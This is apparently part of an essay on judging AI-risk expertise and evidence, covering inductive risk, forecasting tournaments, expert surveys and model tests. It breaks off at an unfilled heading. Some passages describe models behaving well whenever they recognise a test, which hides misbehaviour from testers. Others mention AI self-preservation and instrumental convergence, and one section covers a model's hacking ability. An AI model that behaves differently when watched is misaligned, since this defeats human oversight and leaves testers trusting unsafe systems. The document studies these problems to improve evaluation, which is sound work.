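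By the same reasoning, some people without qualifications are experts. When radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster reached the hills of Cumbria in northern England, local sheep farmers knew how their animals grazed and where rainwater ran. This knowledge mattered for limiting the contamination, but government scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers had contributory expertise and that the scientists should have learned enough about farming to use it. A body governing AI might similarly need to learn from nurses or fraud investigators. But being affected by a technology does not by itself make someone an expert on it. Collins and Evans stress that parents who saw signs of autism soon after their child's MMR vaccination could not tell from this whether the vaccine had caused them.

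### How much evidence is enough?

Even within their own field, experts may have to make decisions that their training doesn't cover. Collins and Evans discuss an imaginary case in which strong gravitational waves cause cancer in people who live near power lines. Physicists would have no new reason to think such waves existed, but they might report their doubts differently, because a possibility too remote to justify more physics research could still be worth guarding against if lives depended on it.

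Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives the classic argument that this risk brings ethics into science:

1. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
2. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
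4. How bad a mistake would be is partly an ethical question.

For example, we would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before testing the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

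Inductive risk also arises well before anyone reaches a conclusion. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines a study, published in 1978, in which Dow Chemical's toxicologists fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Other pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1980 and 1990 and found different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

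A pathologist studying animals dosed with dioxin must decide whether borderline growths are cancer. Counting them all as harmless will make dioxin look safer and may expose the public to more of it, while counting them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. The usual remedy for bias is to hide which slides came from dosed animals, but at the two higher doses the liver damage revealed them. An AI evaluator faces a similar choice when deciding whether a model's partly correct instructions for making a toxin count as dangerous help.

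The number of trials matters too. Douglas notes that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1% rise in cancer. Similarly, if a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 100 attempts, evaluators who run 50 attempts have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 300 attempts the chance falls to about 5%, but the test costs six times as much. Evaluators can use statistics to calculate how much each extra attempt reduces the chance of missing the danger, but not to decide what chance of a wrong clearance to tolerate. A stricter test will also produce more wrong blocks if it counts ambiguous behaviour as dangerous.

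One reply is that scientists should report a probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of, say, 10% already means accepting the hypothesis that 10% is the right figure. That doesn't quite settle the matter, because an expert can give a range, or say how the figure changes under different assumptions. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment by arguing that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is a poor model of how scientists reason.

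Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, grants that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. That seems right for an AI body. Its staff could publish every transcript and every possible reading of it, but a minister will see only a page or two, and someone has to choose what to include. OpenAI made such a choice when it announced that it "could not rule out" that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level. If it had required proof of danger, the same tests might have led to a reassuring announcement.

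### A release worth $10 billion

Suppose the experts have done all this well, and everyone accepts their estimate that releasing a certain model would bring benefits worth $10 billion and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The expected loss is the chance of the disaster multiplied by how bad it would be.

| Value placed on the disaster | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
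|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion gain: release |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $10 billion loss: do not release |

The technical estimate is the same in both rows, and no test of the model can show whether the loss from the disaster should be put above or below the break-even point of $10 trillion. Suppose the disaster would kill 500,000 people. Valuing each life at $10 million gives the first row, a loss of $5 trillion, and valuing it at $40 million gives the second, a loss of $20 trillion. Epidemiologists could help estimate the number of deaths, and economists could report how much people pay to avoid smaller risks, but neither could prove that those payments are the right measure of half a million deaths.

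Deciding by expected value is itself a choice. Some people would refuse to risk a disaster of this size even if the calculation favoured release. Others would ask who gets the $10 billion, since the people who gain from the release may not be the people who would die.

But a tenfold error in the experts' estimate of the risk could do more damage than a fourfold disagreement about what lives are worth. If the chance of disaster is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 billion or $200 billion, depending on the valuation, and either is more than the benefit of release. If it is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $500 million or $2 billion, and either is less than the benefit. The two valuations give different answers only when the chance is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500.

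### How much of the objection survives

The critics have not shown that other experts would better predict AI's effects. In May 2026 Cowen told a conference that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but would change most jobs (Lichtenberg 2026). He may be right, but his record of predicting the effects of advanced AI is no longer than Hinton's. In a 2023 column, he described the AI debate as largely a clash of prior beliefs, without the shared models and data that economists use when they argue about the minimum wage. He conceded that the question of who is an expert on such beliefs "isn't quite answerable".

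Historical examples don't settle the question either. The forum post *Against Conflating Expertise* says that a master mechanic of Gutenberg's time would not have been the best person to predict how printing would change the world. When a reader asked for cases in which outsiders had foreseen an invention's effects better than its inventors, the reply named the internet and nuclear weapons, and credited the novelist Wilkie Collins with first proposing mutually assured destruction. One novelist's good guess is weak evidence that novelists in general predict well, because nobody has counted their wrong guesses.

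Some important questions are narrow and factual, such as whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. A careful experiment can do much to answer that question. The experiment needs biologists as well as machine-learning researchers, but not a theory of society. Mittelsteadt accepts that technologists can speak about what AI can do.

Governments also need technical staff to make their rules work. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of research, and found that many rules relied on tools that did not exist. For instance, developers had to report large training runs, but regulators could not verify whether a company was carrying one out. A body run by economists and lawyers could easily write more such rules.

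The natural solution is to hire from several disciplines, which answers most of the complaint about missing knowledge but works only if the newcomers can influence which questions the body asks. The Biden administration added an economist to the supporting staff of Congress's task force on computing, yet the task force's report still had just two paragraphs on the economic problem. Collins and Evans add that when two kinds of expert must combine what they know, only the side that has learned to talk to the other can take responsibility for doing it. In an AI body, that is likely to mean technical staff who have learned some economics or economists who have spent years around models, and a committee with one member from each field may have neither.

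Hiring from more fields would not settle the choice between $5 trillion and $20 trillion. A philosopher could clarify the reasons for each figure, and an economist could show what each would imply for other risks, but neither has more right than an engineer to choose for everyone else. A body that only tests models can largely avoid the problem by publishing its estimate, how it treated borderline results and what would change its answer, but a body that licenses models cannot, because every approval implies some view of how bad a disaster would be, even if the figure is never written down. The objection is therefore a good reason to have someone who answers to the public set the acceptable level of risk, but a weak reason to keep experts from estimating the risk.

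## How can an outsider tell who is an expert on AI risk?

Suppose one adviser tells a minister that a new model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, and another puts the chance at 1 in 10,000. If the first is right, she should block the $10 billion release discussed above, and if the second is right, she should allow it. She asked for advice because she can't estimate the chance herself, so it is hard to see how she could tell which adviser is better at estimating it.

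In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He argues that a minister who can't follow the reasons of two advisers can still have good grounds for thinking that one adviser's reasons are better than the other's.

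### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a layperson can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how others rate their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to outsiders, who can't tell whether most of the technical claims in them are true. An outsider can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of expertise, but warns that a practised speaker can give the same impression without knowing more. The sign is especially weak in arguments about future AI systems, because either side can always answer one speculation with another. It is more useful in disputes about a particular test, because questions about how the testers ran it usually have definite answers.

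Agreement among experts is additional evidence only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose an expert calls a dangerous model dangerous 80% of the time, and a safe one dangerous 40% of the time. Her warning doubles the odds that the model is dangerous. A warning from a second, equally accurate expert who ran his own test would double them again. If he just repeats whatever she says, like the slavish followers of a guru in Goldman's example, his warning adds nothing, however many others do the same. The second expert doesn't have to work alone, but he must be more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong, perhaps because he looked hard for mistakes in her reasoning. An open letter with hundreds of signatures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if most signatories took their views from the same few people.

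Ratings and credentials are also evidence of what other experts think of someone. A degree, for example, shows that established experts approved of its holder. Both are only as reliable as the judgement of the people who award them.

An outsider can find out about experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may be innocent, for example if companies pay for studies of the drugs they expect to work. Both of the minister's advisers could have an interest, since an employee of an AI company may gain from playing down the danger, and a researcher with grants for preventing catastrophes may gain from playing it up. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because the experts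 an outsider would consult about it share it too.

Track records may be the best evidence of the five. It takes astronomy to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic has fixed the car. An outsider who checks enough claims like these can find out who knows a subject without learning it. But the answers to some of the most important questions about AI risk may come too late, or not at all.

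### When experience produces skill

An expert can also have decades of experience without having learned much from it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions were very good. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

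Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and at first they couldn't explain how. Interviews with them turned up clues that were not yet in the medical literature. A stock picker fails the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a stock was cheap, other traders would already have pushed up its price.

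Questions about AI vary just as much.

| Question | When the answer comes | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker exploit this software flaw? | Minutes to days | Very clear, because the attack works or fails |
| Will a model pass a certain test by next June? | Months | Clear, if everyone agrees on the test beforehand |
| Will a safety method that works on this model work on the next? | Months to years | Partly clear, since a model may behave differently outside tests |
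| Will AI raise unemployment? | Years | Disputed, because much else changes too |
| Will AI cause human extinction? | Possibly never | If it did, nobody would be left to learn from the answer |

People can become very good at finding software flaws by doing it every day, but nobody can practise predicting extinction. Kahneman and Klein also found that skill at one task often doesn't carry over to related tasks. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. This is another reason to doubt that people who are good at testing AI models are also good at predicting their effects. Experts may not notice where their skill ends, because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor.

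Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands, and gave them the disease, which made his hunches look correct. With AI, the opposite can happen if a company fixes a danger after someone warns about it, because the correct warning then looks like a false alarm. And if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, a tester can collect years of reassuring results and grow more confident in a bad method.

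These conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also reason from theory. An astronomer can calculate that an asteroid will hit the Earth without having seen one do so, because she relies on a theory of gravity that other astronomers have checked against thousands of orbits. AI researchers have no theory as well tested about how a system far more capable than today's would behave, so their estimates depend more on judgement.

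### Scoring a track record

An outsider can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. A common method is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose that out of ten events, eight happen.

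| Forecast for every event | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 10 | 0.17 |
| 80% | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| 60% | (8 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) ÷ 10 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who said 90% was overconfident but still did better than the one who said 60%. The one who said 80% was perfectly calibrated but gave no hint about which events would happen. Someone who gave 95% to the eight that happened and 20% to the two that didn't would score 0.01. So the Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

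Ten events are too few to judge a forecaster by. If seven had happened instead of eight, the 90% forecaster would have scored 0.25 and the 60% forecaster 0.22, reversing their ranking. The forecasters must also answer the same questions, or one could get an excellent score by choosing easy ones.

Even a fair comparison of experts' forecasts reveals little about who is better at predicting rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 3% chance by a certain date, another gives it 0.4%, and the date passes without one. The first expert had given that outcome a 97% chance and the second 99.6%, so the odds that the second had the better estimate rise by less than 3% (99.6/97 ≈ 1.027). A minister who began by trusting them equally would now be 50.7% confident in the second. It would take nearly 90 such forecasts, about unrelated catastrophes that all failed to happen, to move the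 odds to 10 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the first expert by 7.5 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help the minister prevent it.

One way to test experts is to ask them to predict near-term, common events on which their theories disagree. An expert who expects AI systems to resist human control might predict more incidents of a certain kind next year than a sceptic would. This is a much better test than waiting for a catastrophe, but the experts may agree about next year and disagree only about the next 30 years. Skill also doesn't always carry over between tasks, so a good record on next year's incidents is only indirect evidence that an expert can judge the risk of catastrophe.

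### Fields that only insiders can test

If outsiders can't check an expert's predictions, they may have to ask other experts. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, says this fails in "cognitive islands", which are fields where only experts can recognise other experts. These fields have no test whose results an outsider could understand, and no connection to another field that has such a test.

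Most passengers couldn't check an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them a reason to trust the profession and the licences it awards. Aeronautical engineering is therefore not an island. Particle physics has no obvious test of its own, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and art are more likely to be islands. He suggests calling a field such as high-end finance a "cognitive swamp", because outside checks exist but are so hard to carry out that the field can behave like an island for a while.

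How easily an outsider can identify an expert depends on the kind of AI risk. Finding software flaws has an obvious test, since outsiders can understand what it means to break into a network. Expertise is harder to judge in research on whether a model will stay under human control, because there are experiments but specialists disagree about what they show. Outsiders have almost no way to test expertise in estimating the chance of extinction.

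Inventing a method that every chatbot uses doesn't show that someone is an expert on whether AI could cause extinction. Nuclear reactors are evidence for particle physics because engineers have to use the physics to build them. Nobody needs a correct opinion about extinction to build a chatbot, so a working chatbot doesn't test its inventor's opinion. The inventor may still know relevant facts that other people don't.

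Nguyen worries mainly about people who start out mistaken. On an island they can choose advisers only by their own judgement, so they tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes, and then grow more confident in those mistakes. This can happen without laziness or bad faith. An expert body would face the same danger if its founding members chose their successors. There would also be no neutral way to certify the members. Nguyen points out that libertarians and progressives may agree about who is an economist but disagree about which economists are good. People who fear AI and people who don't are likely to have the same trouble, so a government has reason to appoint members from both camps instead of searching for a ranking that both would accept.

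People with partial knowledge can do better than this suggests. Nguyen gives the example of a student whose academic adviser keeps raising arguments that the student, on reflection, finds better than his own. The student can reasonably conclude that the adviser knows more, even though he is using his own judgement. Judging AI experts in this way requires some knowledge of AI, which a minister's staff could acquire.

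### Degrees, citations and jobs

Most outsiders rely on quicker signals. A doctorate in machine learning shows that examiners thought its holder knew the subject, but there is no comparable qualification for judging catastrophic risk. A high citation count shows that other researchers noticed the work, though some may have cited it to disagree. Peer review usually means that a few specialists read a paper and found no fatal mistake, but they seldom repeat the experiments.

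A job at a leading AI company is a stronger signal in one way, because its researchers can study models that nobody outside has seen. But the company also influences what they publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembered policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous recollections of one company, so they are weak evidence about the industry, but they give an outsider a reason to treat a company's published research as a selection from what its staff know.

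Warnings from AI companies are also hard to interpret. A company that calls its own model dangerous seems to be speaking against its own interests, which would normally make the claim more credible. But Transformer argues that such warnings can serve the company by presenting it as the responsible developer that must build the technology before others do.

### Is AI safety research too insular?

Transformer's larger complaint is about the researchers who work on catastrophic risk from AI. Many work at companies or non-profits rather than universities, and publish first on LessWrong, an online forum. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons these researchers gave him for avoiding mainstream venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

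Much of the money comes from a small group of donors. The largest that Transformer discusses, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The researchers tend to live in the same few cities, and many of them are friends. In a paper the article quotes, one team fears that this closeness encourages groupthink about AI systems that scheme against their users. The team compares the work to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists were too ready to see what they hoped to see. Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, say that newcomers who ignore mainstream conferences often rediscover known methods.

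The researchers have a reasonable defence. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and by then the models may have changed. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have chatbots do the reviewing. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post papers online before review. Mainstream reviewers might also have treated AI risk unfairly, since Krueger says most academics dismissed it as "very fringe" until quite recently.

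The charge of insularity is strongest as an objection to judging a claim by how many experts agree with it. If a hundred researchers share funders, friends and a forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a hundred independent researchers. But insularity doesn't show that any particular claim is false. A government could test the researchers' claims by paying sceptics from another field to repeat the most important experiments. If the sceptics got the same results, that would be good evidence for the claims.

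### Papers that no longer show what their authors know

Publishing a good paper used to be evidence of expertise because it was nearly impossible to write one without understanding the subject. AI has weakened that evidence. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that it is becoming more common for AI to produce, almost entirely on its own, work as good as the papers at major conferences in theoretical computer science.

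STOC, one of the leading conferences in that field, changed its rules for 2027 as a result. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the rules changed because authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its public list shows 1,665 for 2027.

Under the new rules, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI and send a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper solely because of a poor talk.

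Other venues have similar problems. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, ran an AI detector on 969 position papers and found that 273 of them (28%) appeared to be significantly AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and researchers may use AI to write up their own ideas, so the conference asked the authors for records of how they had worked. SocArXiv, an online archive for social science, stopped accepting most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025, partly to reduce its moderators' workload (Cohen, 2026). During that period, outsiders could not judge the quality of an AI paper by its absence from the archive.

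Universities have the same difficulty when they hire. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a PhD student in applied mathematics at Cornell, urges hiring committees to state in their current job listings which activities they expect to stay valuable as AI improves, and to give those activities heavy weight. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has sat on asked applicants for three papers and judged their past work on those, not on the number of publications. This weakens the incentive to produce papers in bulk, but three good papers no longer prove that the applicant understands them.

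Losing this signal matters more for AI risk than for theoretical computer science. If an AI writes a proof, readers may learn nothing about the author, but they can still trust the result because other people or a computer can check it. No computer can check an essay arguing that AI will probably escape human control. Now that a careful essay is weaker evidence that its author thought hard about the subject, readers have less reason to trust the essay or its author.

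STOC's remedy is to make authors explain their work, and a government could do the same with prospective advisers. Live questions would be a better test than a recorded talk, which leaves time to rehearse answers that an AI wrote. An official can't judge all the answers alone, but she can invite a specialist who disagrees with the candidate to ask the questions.

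## How well have AI experts' forecasts and safety tests held up?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a contest sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The tournament ran for four months in four stages. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

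By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong …?* reports that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that occurred.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
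| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists came closer than the superforecasters on all four results. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so they are more like one big surprise than four. The specialists may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen, and the specialists were further off. They predicted a 2024 price of $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

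Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The typical participant did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. These formulas had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

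The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whose views on long-term danger deserved more trust. According to Longterm Wiki, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a minister can't use the tournament to choose between the two estimates.

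### Forecasts since 2025

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports its panel's forecasts from August and September 2025, including some about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027. The figure was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities,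 who maintain the software that checked it, certified it as correct.

The panel's question is formally still open, because a "yes" requires a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. Some panellists had given low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules impose a two-year wait, so they were partly predicting how the institute would act. A single event with a 10% chance would also prove little if it happened. But the panel has been too cautious elsewhere as well. In spring 2026 it forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the testing organisation METR measured 3.1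 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed.

Forecasters in another survey came close on most benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. But they expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important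 problem to be about three times what it was.

These errors fit the earlier complaint that AI experts know less about society than about models. But hiring economists might not make the forecasts more accurate. When *Introducing LEAP* compared the panel's professional groups, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. Even if economists give similar answers to computer scientists, they might still improve an expert body by asking different questions.

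### How wording changes the answer

A much larger survey shows how unstable some of these opinions are. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

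The way the question was asked also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave an average answer of 17 years away. Those asked for the chance by specific years gave answers that implied 34 years.

The answers about extinction were inconsistent in another way. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In a separate group, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, and each group had more than 600 members.

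Expert opinion also changes quickly, and the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and their views may not be typical. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, though the team still considers AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. That seems fair, but a law that depended on whether the chance of extinction was 5% or 10% would depend partly on how the survey questions were worded.

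Forecasters can also misread their own surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that its experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events, which is not the same as the probability of that scenario. Readers on an online forum pointed this out, and the institute corrected the report within weeks. Its many distinguished authors had missed the mistake, which is a good argument for publishing the exact wording of every question.

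### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

AI researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to 99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating it. Each estimate combines personal guesses about how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to control, and how well governments will respond.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on or studied AI to find the beliefs behind these numbers. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that we could turn off a misbehaving system and that others exaggerated the risks. People in the second saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation.

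The first group also knew less about safety research. Overall, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Field concludes that explaining such concepts would help. It might, but people may be unfamiliar with the concepts because they already think the danger is imaginary and so have little reason to read about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning. The sample was weak. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

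The overlap between the two camps may be the most useful result for a government. Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a danger can be exaggerated and still be worth working on.

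Members of an expert body may agree that a company should test a model again even if their estimates of the chance of disaster differ a hundredfold. The body could use that agreement to take a joint position. If it has to give a single estimate, the way it combines its members' estimates can determine the result.

Suppose half the members think the $10 billion release from the earlier example has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, half think 1 in 10,000, and everyone values the disaster at $5 trillion. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which makes the expected loss $25 billion, so the body should block the release. The geometric mean (multiply the two estimates and take the square root) is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $5 billion, so the body should allow it. Forecasters use both methods, and no fact about the model shows which is right here. A minister given only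 a single figure also wouldn't know that the members disagreed. The body would do better to report both estimates, the reasons for each, and what evidence would change the members' minds.

More evidence may not bring the estimates together quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on its panel in June 2026 put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. So part of the disagreement about danger is about how fast AI will progress, and events will settle that part sooner. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%.

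### What a test result can hide

Tests of the models themselves have problems too, and one is that models become too good for them. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report that leading models score above 90% on MMLU, the exam benchmark from the 2022 tournament. Once most models get nearly everything right, the test can't show which is more capable, or how much more capable the next one is. The same organisations built a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. The best score was 8% in early 2025, and by November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

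A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests out of five. Testers will see it misbehave in only 1% of runs. If its successor recognises every test, they will see no misbehaviour and may conclude that the company has fixed the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, recorded more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being tested.

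Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by copying real work more closely, or look inside the model for signs that it has detected a possible test. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of what it does for customers. But a rare kind of misbehaviour may not appear in those records until it has done harm.

Finally, a test result may not hold for the next model, as the Council on Foreign Relations article warned, and a failed attack is especially easy to misread. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. By December, newer models from OpenAI had broken into the institute's hardest test network. The April finding was correct, but if anyone took it to mean that well-defended networks were safe from AI, that conclusion was out of date within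 months.

All three problems mostly lead testers to underestimate danger. A successful attack proves that the model can carry it out under the test conditions, while a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't find the right instructions or tools. Tests can also overestimate danger, for example when they include no defenders or give the model help that an attacker wouldn't have. Still, a body that treats finding no danger as proof of safety will tend to clear models it shouldn't.

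### Was the alarm about Mythos justified?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) called such models a national security risk that required urgent action. Others suspected marketing, and a critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

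Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Chauvin, Barry and colleagues, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills, finding flaws in software and exploiting them. It found that Mythos Preview was a large step forward in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence on finding flaws was unclear. Participants in Project Glasswing had reported many more flaws than usual, but they had also spent much more money looking, and nobody could separate the effect of the model from that of the spending.

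The people who raised the alarm were right about one of the two skills, but nobody had shown that they were right about the other. Mythos was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. Sceptics had reasonably argued against panic because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks and its release had caused no catastrophe. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answered critics who had called him alarmist by saying he was 50/50 on the question, a sensible position before the review.

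Stating the finding as seven months is also helpful. If the trend had continued, other models would have reached the same level by about November, so holding back Mythos could give defenders some extra months but not lasting protection. If an expert body published its warnings in this form and rated each skill separately, they would be easier to check later than a warning that a model is dangerous.

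### When the tests reached real systems

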